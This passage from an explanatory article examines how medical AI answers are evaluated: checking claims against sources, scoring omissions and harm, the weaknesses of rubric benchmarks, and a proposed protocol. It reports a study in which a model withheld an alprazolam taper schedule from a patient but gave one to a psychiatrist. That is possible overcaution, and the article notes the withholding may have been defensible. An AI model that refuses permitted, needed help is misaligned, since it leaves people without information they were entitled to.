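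A second experiment by Fox and colleagues shows how much the instructions matter. They gave one model 1,295 possible errors in the notes, each with the full note and transcript. The model confirmed 9.3% when told to dismiss an alleged error whenever it could defend doing so, and 79.0% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The first instruction is the strict one here because it made errors harder to confirm, whereas "strict" had the opposite effect in the Augnito study. The researchers conclude that neither figure is the true rate.

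Clinicians also disagree with each other. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in notes were genuine, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.24. So a judge model that matches one group of clinicians might not match another.

### Correct claims that a source check flags

Strict checking flags some correct statements. In the cardiology audit by Masimov and colleagues, 50 of the 606 flagged claims were correct according to another source, and 37 followed a different edition of the guideline.

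The guideline didn't contradict any of the 50 claims, so the verifier should have labelled them unverifiable rather than refuted. Given the same passages, GPT-5.4 labelled 27 unverifiable, two supported and 21 refuted. A verifier that distinguishes missing evidence from contradicting evidence would therefore avoid many of these wrong refutations, but it still couldn't identify which of the unverifiable claims were true. Even people can find that hard. The researchers first classed three of the 18 distinct claims in this group as hallucinations, and reclassified them only after the internist's review.

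The 37 claims from other editions may no longer be right if the recommendation has been superseded. A doctor who asks what the 2024 guideline recommends should get the 2024 threshold, even if the model's figure was correct in 2020. Rewriting produced a correct final claim for six of the eight distinct claims in this group.

The supplied source can itself be outdated. If a hospital loads an old guideline into its system, a strict verifier will flag a model for giving the current advice. *FaithBench* (2024), a test set for summaries, explicitly counts "water is odorless" as a hallucination if the passage states that water has a smell. This rule is sensible for testing whether a model follows its source, but a clinic also needs someone to check that the source is current.

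The 87 claims make up 14% of the flags, while the verifier's own errors make up 39%. So in this study, poor reading by the verifier caused more of the flags than the narrow choice of source did. But the audit probably understates how often correct claims go beyond the guideline, because it left out the unverifiable claims, where most of these correct claims should be.

A second source can resolve some of these cases without anyone having to decide what is "reasonable". When the supplied reference does not settle a claim, Jang and colleagues search 346,691 passages from medical textbooks and StatPearls, a clinical reference work. A judge model then compares the claim with the 20 best matches. Those passages would very likely support the velmorane claim about strokes.

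This method can also misjudge claims. Jang and colleagues count a claim as fabricated if neither source supports or refutes it, which would include a true finding too recent for the textbooks. An old textbook could confirm an outdated claim, such as the threshold of 175 beats per minute in the cardiology study. When a claim passes only the second check, a reader needs to know which source supported it.

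### Choosing a standard for each use

Strict checking is most justified when a tool is advertised as answering from a named guideline, because the doctor is asking what that document recommends. A correct claim from outside the guideline is still useful, but the tool should label it as an addition. Otherwise the doctor may assume the guideline supports it.

A drafted note is a harder case because the transcript is an incomplete record of the consultation. Doctors notice things nobody says aloud and draw conclusions they don't share with the patient. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) deals with this by labelling each claim in the clinician's own note according to whether the transcript supports it. It isn't fair to penalize a model for omitting something that was never in the recording. A drafted note may also correctly contain something the transcript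 lacks, and the doctor who was in the room can confirm it. Someone who asks a chatbot a medical question usually can't confirm the answer, because they don't already know it.

Abridge, which also drafts clinical notes, has a more careful scheme than Augnito's. Its paper *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* separates reasonable inferences from questionable ones. An inference is reasonable if other interpretations are highly unlikely and most clinicians would confidently draw the same conclusion from the transcript alone. Abridge's example is a note that infers diabetes from a conversation about metformin and HbA1c. Even this inference can be wrong, since doctors also prescribe metformin for prediabetes. Abridge acknowledges that clinicians may disagree about what is reasonable.

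The main risk of accepting inferences is that later readers may take them as established facts. In the Augnito example, the doctor orders tests and never names a diagnosis, but the printed note lists "peptic ulcer disease" without "likely". Even a diagnosis marked "possible" can cause trouble. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* inserted unconfirmed diagnoses into hospital records and had other models summarize the records. The main model carried over 24.6% of the diagnoses that commonly accompany the patient's condition and 16.1% of those that rarely do, almost always as possibilities.

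A clinician on the team reviewed 24 of these cases and judged that 14 of the inserted diagnoses had no support in the record. Seven of the 14 reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of those were likely to prompt unnecessary tests or change the patient's care. The sample is small, but these findings are a good reason to label inferences in a note so that the doctor can confirm or delete them before signing.

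The objection to strict checking is strongest for general health advice. Often no source is supplied, and someone asking about a new symptom wants correct and useful advice, whichever document it comes from. A model limited to one leaflet might leave out what the person needs. The relevant tests here are whether the advice is correct and whether following it could cause harm.

### Support and harm are separate measurements

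How much harm a claim could do is a separate question from whether a source supports it. The velmorane answer also leaves out the passage's instruction to measure blood pressure again after four weeks, an omission that no earlier check has caught.

| Part of the advice | Checked against the passage | Likely result if the doctor follows the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lower blood pressure reduces stroke risk | Unsupported, but true | No harm |
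| Grapefruit juice raises the drug's level | Unsupported and false | The patient avoids grapefruit juice for no reason |
| Same starting dose in severe kidney disease | Contradicted | The patient starts on twice the recommended dose |
| Measure blood pressure again after four weeks | Never checked, because the answer omits it | The doctor may not notice that the dose is wrong |

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that scores harm directly. Its 100 cases come from questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. The researchers listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take across these cases, and three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9 for how far its benefits outweighed its harms.

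Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher counts as a harm of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower counts as a harm of commission. The further the rating is from 5, the more serious the error. A mild error has a weight of 1, a moderate one 8 and a severe one 24. The researchers chose these weights partly because the ranking of models stayed stable under them, so the weights aren't an estimate of how much worse a severe injury is.

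Suppose a case calls for four actions, and omitting them would be a severe error, a moderate error and two mild ones. An answer that leaves out only the most important action includes three of the four, or 75%. Its weighted recall is much lower:

(8 + 1 + 1) / (24 + 8 + 1 + 1) = 29%

If the answer recommends nothing inappropriate, its precision is 100%, and the combined F1 score is 45%. A guideline could fully support every sentence in it.

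The benchmark's main results cover 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources. Depending on the system, following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing carried the same risk in 37% of cases, yet an empty answer would pass a check that looks only for unsupported claims, because it makes no claims.

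These figures describe potential harm, not injuries to patients. They may also overstate the number of omissions, because the automatic grader often marked an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions involved counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. NOHARM didn't evaluate citations, so it can't show whether the safer systems also gave better-supported advice.

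In a randomized part of the same study, 101 physicians wrote better plans when they could consult GPT-5.4, but they often left out appropriate recommendations the model had given them.

Caution can also lead models to omit information. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested models with a question from a patient who had taken a high dose of alprazolam, a sedative, for three years. The patient had ten days of pills left and a six-week wait for a psychiatrist, and asked how to reduce the dose. In all five graded replies, Claude Opus declined to give a schedule, though it correctly warned that stopping suddenly was dangerous and suggested ways to get an emergency prescription. When a psychiatrist asked instead, it gave a schedule every time. Checking the claims in the replies to the patient would not reveal that the schedule was missing.

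Holding it back may not have been wrong, since ten days is too short for a safe full taper according to the benchmark's own reference answer. Gringras also chose scenarios in which caution conflicts with helpfulness, so the results don't apply to ordinary questions. Such omissions are also hard to measure. One model grader found some harm from omission in 551 replies, but a second grader gave 477 of those a score of zero.

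### Finding what an answer leaves out

Model judges are poor at detecting omissions even when they have the source. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one planted error, then measured how often a judge gave the faulty note the lower score (50% by chance). Eight judge designs did so 79–94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50–63% of the time when it was a missing fact.

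The researchers attribute this to the judge having no text to examine when it is asked whether anything is missing. They got better results by having a model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version of this method detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. Another detected 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both still missed most of the notes with omissions, partly because a fact deleted from one section may still appear in another.

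For velmorane, the list would include the instruction to measure blood pressure after four weeks, and searching the answer would show that it is missing. But a list drawn from the passage can reveal only omissions of what the passage contains. If velmorane were unsafe in pregnancy and the passage didn't mention it, an answer without that warning would pass both the claim check and the omission check. To catch that omission, a checker would need a list of what the patient's case requires, written by people who know the medicine, as in NOHARM.

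## How to design an evaluation that measures plausibility and support separately

A quick way to find out what a medical benchmark measures is to add the false sentence about velmorane and grapefruit juice to a good answer and work out whether the score would fall. On most widely used benchmarks, the score would barely change.

### What current benchmarks score

MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of medical licensing exams. A model earns a point for picking the right option, whatever else it writes, so the grapefruit sentence would not lower its score. The test also no longer separates the best systems. Bruce reported in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (2026) that Darwin, a model from the medical AI company OpenEvidence, got every question right.

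PubMedQA and BioASQ base their answers on research abstracts, so they seem closer to a support check. In PubMedQA, however, the model only has to answer yes, no or maybe, and the score ignores any explanation. BioASQ, a yearly competition, is stricter. A wrong extra item in a list lowers the score, and experts rate paragraph-length answers partly on the precision of their information, so an expert might mark down an answer for the grapefruit sentence. BioASQ also scores these paragraphs automatically by their word overlap with a reference answer, and the grapefruit sentence would hardly change that score.

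HealthBench, from OpenAI, scores free-text replies against a list of criteria called a rubric. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar Chinese benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, and a grader model marks which criteria a reply meets. The score is the reply's total points divided by the most it could earn.

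Suppose the rubric for the velmorane question gives 10 points for starting at 5 mg in severe kidney disease, 5 for rechecking blood pressure after four weeks and 5 for clear wording. An answer that does all three scores 20 out of 20, with or without the grapefruit sentence, because no criterion covers drug interactions. If the physicians had deducted 5 points for an invented interaction, the answer with that sentence would still score 15 out of 20.

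The choice of criteria also greatly affects the total score. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 with reasoning scored 67.2% on the full benchmark, 46.2% on a hard subset, and 95.7% on a version whose criteria at least two physicians had validated.

HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026, applies the same method to 525 conversations with clinicians. It also adjusts for length, because longer replies tend to meet more criteria. The coefficient in the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) works out to a deduction of about 2.9 points out of 100 for every extra 1,000 characters. The 60-character grapefruit sentence would lower the score by at most 0.2 points, the same as a true sentence of that length.

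With this adjustment, and without extended reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59.1 and Claude Opus 5 scored 57.8. Answers written by physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7 at launch, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The material is deliberately difficult. About a third of the examples come from physicians trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and the hardest conversations are over-represented by a factor of 3.5, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. A score of 59 doesn't mean that 59% of a model's claims are right.

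*InclusionMed* (2026), a comparison of 22 models from November, breaks down HealthBench Professional scores by skill. Among the ten leading models, the median was 69.1 for patient communication but 47.0 for medical calculation. GPT-6 Astra scored highest on both, with 82.0 and 56.3. Few cases test either skill, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that a good overall score can depend heavily on how well a model communicates. *InclusionMed* left the original HealthBench out of its index because eight models of very different ability got similar scores on it.

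### Errors that rubrics miss

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, ran a large-scale test similar to the grapefruit test. They collected replies from OpenAI's o3 model, had another model insert one error into each, and scored both versions with the benchmark's rubric and grader. The errors covered 13 types, including wrong doses, missed contraindications and invented studies.

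On the benchmarks HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench, the most common result was a tie. The summary measure is the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, counting each tie as half. Chance would give 0.5, and HealthBench reached 0.599, so the original won only about 20 percentage points more often than it lost. HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question, was close to chance. In one example, a hundredfold dose error made no visible difference to the score.

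Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 of the pairs, with two reviewers per pair. In 80.3% of their verdicts, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the pairs. They agreed strongly that wrong doses and thresholds mattered, but the rubrics were particularly bad at catching these errors.

A physician who writes a rubric can list the facts a good answer needs, but can't list every wrong number or false addition a model might produce. A rubric therefore works best when one of its criteria states the exact fact that an answer gets wrong. Farrow and colleagues confirmed this using very detailed rubrics on the difficult pairs in MedHallu. When they removed the criteria that checked specific facts, the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%.

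They also tried a simplified version of SAFE, the search-based claim checker, on 380 pairs of replies with equal scores on the HealthBench rubrics. SAFE picked out the planted error and flagged it as unsupported in about 78% of the pairs. It also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original replies, but nobody had verified those replies, so some of the flags may have been right. Claim checking can find errors that a rubric misses, but people still have to audit the flags.

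InclusionMed-DxFiles, a recent benchmark that is part of *InclusionMed*, penalizes some unsupported additions. It uses 312 published hospital cases and gives a model credit only if its main diagnosis is right and the case supports every other diagnosis it offers. The rule covers only diagnoses, so it would not penalize an invented drug interaction.

### A protocol

None of these benchmarks reports how reasonable an answer seems separately from whether a source supports it. An evaluation that reports the two separately could follow seven steps.

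1. Fix the source before generating any answers, and publish its edition, its date and the sections the model receives. Without the date, nobody can tell whether 175 beats per minute is an invention or the previous edition's threshold. The sections matter because the next page of a guideline may support a claim that the supplied page doesn't.

2. Use questions like those people ask, including vague and incomplete ones. In *MedHalu*, medical experts who looked for hallucinated answers had a macro F1 of 0.79 on short questions that other experts had written from health articles. On longer questions that members of the public had sent to the US National Library of Medicine, it was only 0.57. That second group was small, but tidy questions may make errors look easier to catch than they are. Collect several answers to each question too, since a model's worst answer can be much poorer than its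 average one. On HealthBench, worst-case performance was about a third lower, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025).

3. Have one group rate plausibility from the question and answer alone. Ask how reasonable the answer seems, and publish the exact wording along with the raters' qualifications. The raters should resemble the people who will use the tool. If they see the source, as the reviewers in the textbook study did, their scores don't measure plausibility.

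4. Have different people check every claim against the source without seeing the plausibility ratings. Claims work better than sentences for this. In VeriFact, a study of hospital summaries that Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Authority*, describe, 19.8% of sentences were invalid as statements to check, compared with 0.4% of atomic claims. Two checkers should work independently, and the researchers should report how often they agreed before discussing their differences.

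5. Label each claim as supported, absent but correct, absent and wrong, or contradicted. Separating the two kinds of absent claim takes a second source, which the checkers should name. They also need a way to record that they couldn't settle a claim, or that the supplied source itself seems wrong or out of date.

6. Record omissions against a list of what a good answer must contain. Clinicians should write the list before they see any answers, because a fluent answer could influence what they think is necessary. The claim check can't replace this step, since it would pass an empty answer.

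7. Publish a table that crosses the plausibility ratings with the claim labels, so that readers can calculate u.

The table below shows invented results for 200 answers. Each answer appears once, in the row for its most serious label.

| Most serious label in the answer | Top-rated | Lower-rated | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim supported | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Absent but correct | 36 | 14 | 50 |
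| Absent and wrong | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Contradicted | 16 | 10 | 26 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Here 80% of the answers got the top rating and 50% were fully supported, a gap of 30 points. Of the 160 top-rated answers, 70 contained an unsupported claim, so u is 44%. Readers who consider unsupported but correct claims harmless can use the same table to count only the 34 top-rated answers with a wrong claim, which is 21% of the top-rated answers.

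Of all 200 answers in the table, 25% contained a wrong claim, so choosing only top-rated answers would have reduced the risk by just four percentage points.

### Estimating errors without checking every claim

With seven claims each, the 200 answers contain 1,400 claims. Reviewers in the textbook study took 2.05 minutes per judgement. At that speed, one person would need about 48 hours to check every claim by hand, and two people each checking all of them would need about 96 hours in total.

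Other studies suggest that two minutes per judgement is about right. In VeriFact, clinicians spent 1,618 hours judging 13,290 statements, which is 2.4 minutes per judgement if three clinicians judged each one. In *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* (Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn, 2026), three pharmacists each checked an answer with 16 claims. They averaged 18 minutes, including the time to look up sources, or just over a minute per claim.

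Running a verifier on all 1,400 claims and having people check only a selection takes less human work. Suppose the verifier flags 100 claims as wrong. People audit all 100 and confirm that 45 are wrong, a share close to the 47% in the cardiology audit. They also check a random 100 of the 1,300 accepted claims and find 3 wrong.

| Verifier's verdict | Claims | Checked by people | Found wrong | Estimated wrong in total |
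|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 100 | 45 | 45 |
| Accepted | 1,300 | 100 | 3 | 39 |
| All | 1,400 | 200 | 48 | 84 |

At a rate of three wrong claims in 100, about 39 in 1,300 would be wrong. Adding the 45 confirmed errors gives 84 wrong claims, or 6.0% of the 1,400 total. Counting every flagged claim as wrong would give 100, or 7.1%.

The two rates look similar because the verifier's mistakes nearly cancel out. Of the 100 claims it flagged, 45 were wrong and 55 were sound, and it missed about 39 of the estimated 84 errors. A hospital that deleted every flagged claim would lose 55 sound statements and still show its doctors about 39 wrong ones.

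The estimate of 39 is uncertain because it depends on only three claims. A 95% confidence interval for 3 in 100 runs from about 1.0% to 8.5%, or 13 to 110 of the accepted claims. Adding the 45 confirmed errors gives a total of 58 to 155, or an error rate of 4.1% to 11.1%. This range covers only the uncertainty from sampling the accepted claims, not mistakes by the checkers, and it would be wider if errors cluster in certain answers.

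Checking more accepted claims would narrow the range. If people checked 400 and found 12 wrong, the estimate would still be 6.0%, but the range would be 4.8% to 8.0%. Checking the extra 300 claims would take one person about ten hours.

A random sample of claims still can't fill in the cross-table, so the team has to sample whole answers to estimate u. Checking every claim in 28 top-rated answers would take just under seven hours, about as long as checking the 200 claims in the example. If 12 of the 28 answers contained an unsupported claim, the estimate of u would be 43%, with a range of 27% to 61%. In that time, a team can roughly estimate either the error rate or u, and it should decide which one it needs before it starts.

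### Using models as judges

A model can do the same work far faster. In the study by Ryan and colleagues, GPT-4o took 42 seconds to check an answer that took the pharmacists 18 minutes, but it missed a dangerous inconsistency. The answer was for a woman who thought she might be pregnant and was taking isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. The answer told her in one place to stop the drug after a positive pregnancy test and in another to stop immediately. The pharmacists considered stopping immediately essential. GPT-4o, which had also written the answer, rated all 13 claims it picked out as true, and it didn't find this contradiction even when the researchers asked it to look for contradictions.

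The same model agreed with the pharmacists on all 20 one-line medical statements, half of which were false. Testing a judge on short, isolated statements can therefore make it look more reliable than it is on full answers.

Overall agreement can also be misleading. Genovese and colleagues describe a study by Diekmann and colleagues in which five models and three experts judged 1,080 answers to patients' questions. On average, the models matched the experts' median verdict 97.6% of the time on whether an answer agreed with scientific consensus, but only 68.2% of the time on whether something was missing. Seriously wrong answers were rare, so the 97.6% figure is weak evidence that the models can detect them. A better test in the same study used 35 plausible answers that contradicted the consensus, and the models caught nearly all of them.

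A model judge may also favour text written by other models. In one experiment that Genovese and colleagues describe, GPT-4 scored summaries by GPT-3.5 higher than summaries by people, even when human raters preferred the human ones. On general trivia, a panel of smaller models from different families agreed with people more closely than GPT-4 did (kappa 0.906 against 0.841), but it's unclear whether this holds in medicine.

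Changing the judge can shift scores by more than the difference between two leading models. *MeditronFO* (2026) graded one OpenAI model's HealthBench replies with Google's Gemma instead of the original grader, GPT-4.1. The model scored 6.9 points higher than OpenAI had published, and 11.6 points higher on the hard subset. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were only 1.3 points apart on HealthBench Professional. Scores are comparable only when the same version of the same judge produced them.

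Model judges can also help check the human labels. In *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026), three models grade each criterion after an expert does. If at least two of them disagree with the expert, the criterion goes back to the clinician, whose decision is final. This can catch slips with little extra work, but nobody rechecks mistakes that the expert and the models share. Adding a random sample of undisputed criteria to those sent back would reveal some of these mistakes and keep the clinician from knowing which verdicts the models had disputed.

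A model is a poor substitute for human plausibility raters, because plausibility ratings are meant to measure what convinces people. It makes more sense to use a model for a first check of whether evidence supports the answers, with people reviewing the answers it flags and a sample of those it accepts.

### Reporting guidelines and regulation

Two reporting guidelines from 2025 cover much of what a reader needs to interpret these studies. The Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART) is for studies of chatbots that give health advice. Under CHART, researchers should identify the model and its version, give the prompts, and explain how they defined and judged a good answer. TRIPOD-LLM covers language models in healthcare more broadly. Under it, researchers should report who labelled the data, what experience the labellers had and how far they agreed. Following both guidelines would have prevented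 much of the confusion over whether the reviewers in the textbook study were clinicians or students. But because they cover reporting, a study can follow both in full and still collect only plausibility ratings.

US law gives developers a more direct reason to care about support. It excludes some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, but only if the software is meant to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. The exclusion doesn't apply to tools for patients, and it sets no maximum rate of unsupported claims. But if the software recommends a dose and cites a guideline that doesn't contain it, a doctor who checks the citation can't review the basis for that dose. A developer that relies on this exclusion should be able to show how often the cited sources support the software's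 claims, and high ratings from physicians who never opened those sources don't measure that.
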